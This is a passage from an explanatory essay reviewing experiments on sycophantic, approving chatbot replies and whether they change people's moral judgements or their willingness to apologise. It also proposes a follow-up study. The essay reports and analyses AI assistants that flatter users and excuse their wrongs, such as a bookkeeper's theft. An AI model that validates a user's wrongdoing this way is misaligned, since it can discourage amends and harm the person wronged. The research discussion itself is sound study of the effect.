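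The experiment also measured "moral values" only through ratings of eight short descriptions. Arguing for leniency had no significant effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved. The participants were judging strangers, and an assistant that sympathises with the bookkeeper usually has no instructions to change her mind about theft. The experiment shows that a short conversation can have lasting effects when a chatbot is trying to persuade someone, but not that an ordinary sympathetic answer would.

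Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal questions with either an approving or a neutral assistant in 12 sessions over three weeks. Those with the approving assistant ended up no less intellectually humble than those with the neutral one. They spent about as much time with other people but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

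### Explaining the wrong and naming it in the same reply

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people make amends after a reply like the fuller one to the sleepless bookkeeper, which explains sympathetically why she took the money and also says that it was wrong. The warm, disapproving replies in Cheng's first experiment come closest. One told the man who announced the pregnancy that he had been in the wrong this time but probably hadn't meant to upset anyone. That reply is kind and clear, but it doesn't explore why he did it or weigh anything he might say in his defence.

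Adding the explanation could help or hurt. If the assistant showed that it understood about the rent, the bookkeeper might accept its judgement more readily and confess sooner. Or she might remember the part about sleeplessness and forget the rest. Given Cruz and Mata's results, the second outcome is a real possibility.

In the live chats, the researchers also told both chatbots not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one, so neither would have proposed an apology unprompted. An ordinary assistant would probably suggest something, and saying "I think you should tell him before he finds out" might do more for the employer than any judgement about blame.

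Researchers could give people who have wronged someone the same sympathetic explanation of what they did, with or without a sentence naming the wrong, and with or without a suggested next step. Other participants would get only questions from the assistant, or would not use one. A few weeks later, the researchers would ask whether each participant had apologised or put things right, and check with the person they wronged where possible.

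Researchers could hardly run this experiment on people who have stolen from their employers, because some participants would get a reply that might persuade them to keep the money. Cheng and colleagues kept to fairly minor conflicts partly to avoid prompting harmful actions. A follow-up would probably also have to use minor wrongs such as broken promises and unkind remarks. Its results would apply to the bookkeeper only if people decide whether to confess a theft in much the same way as they decide whether to apologise for a remark.
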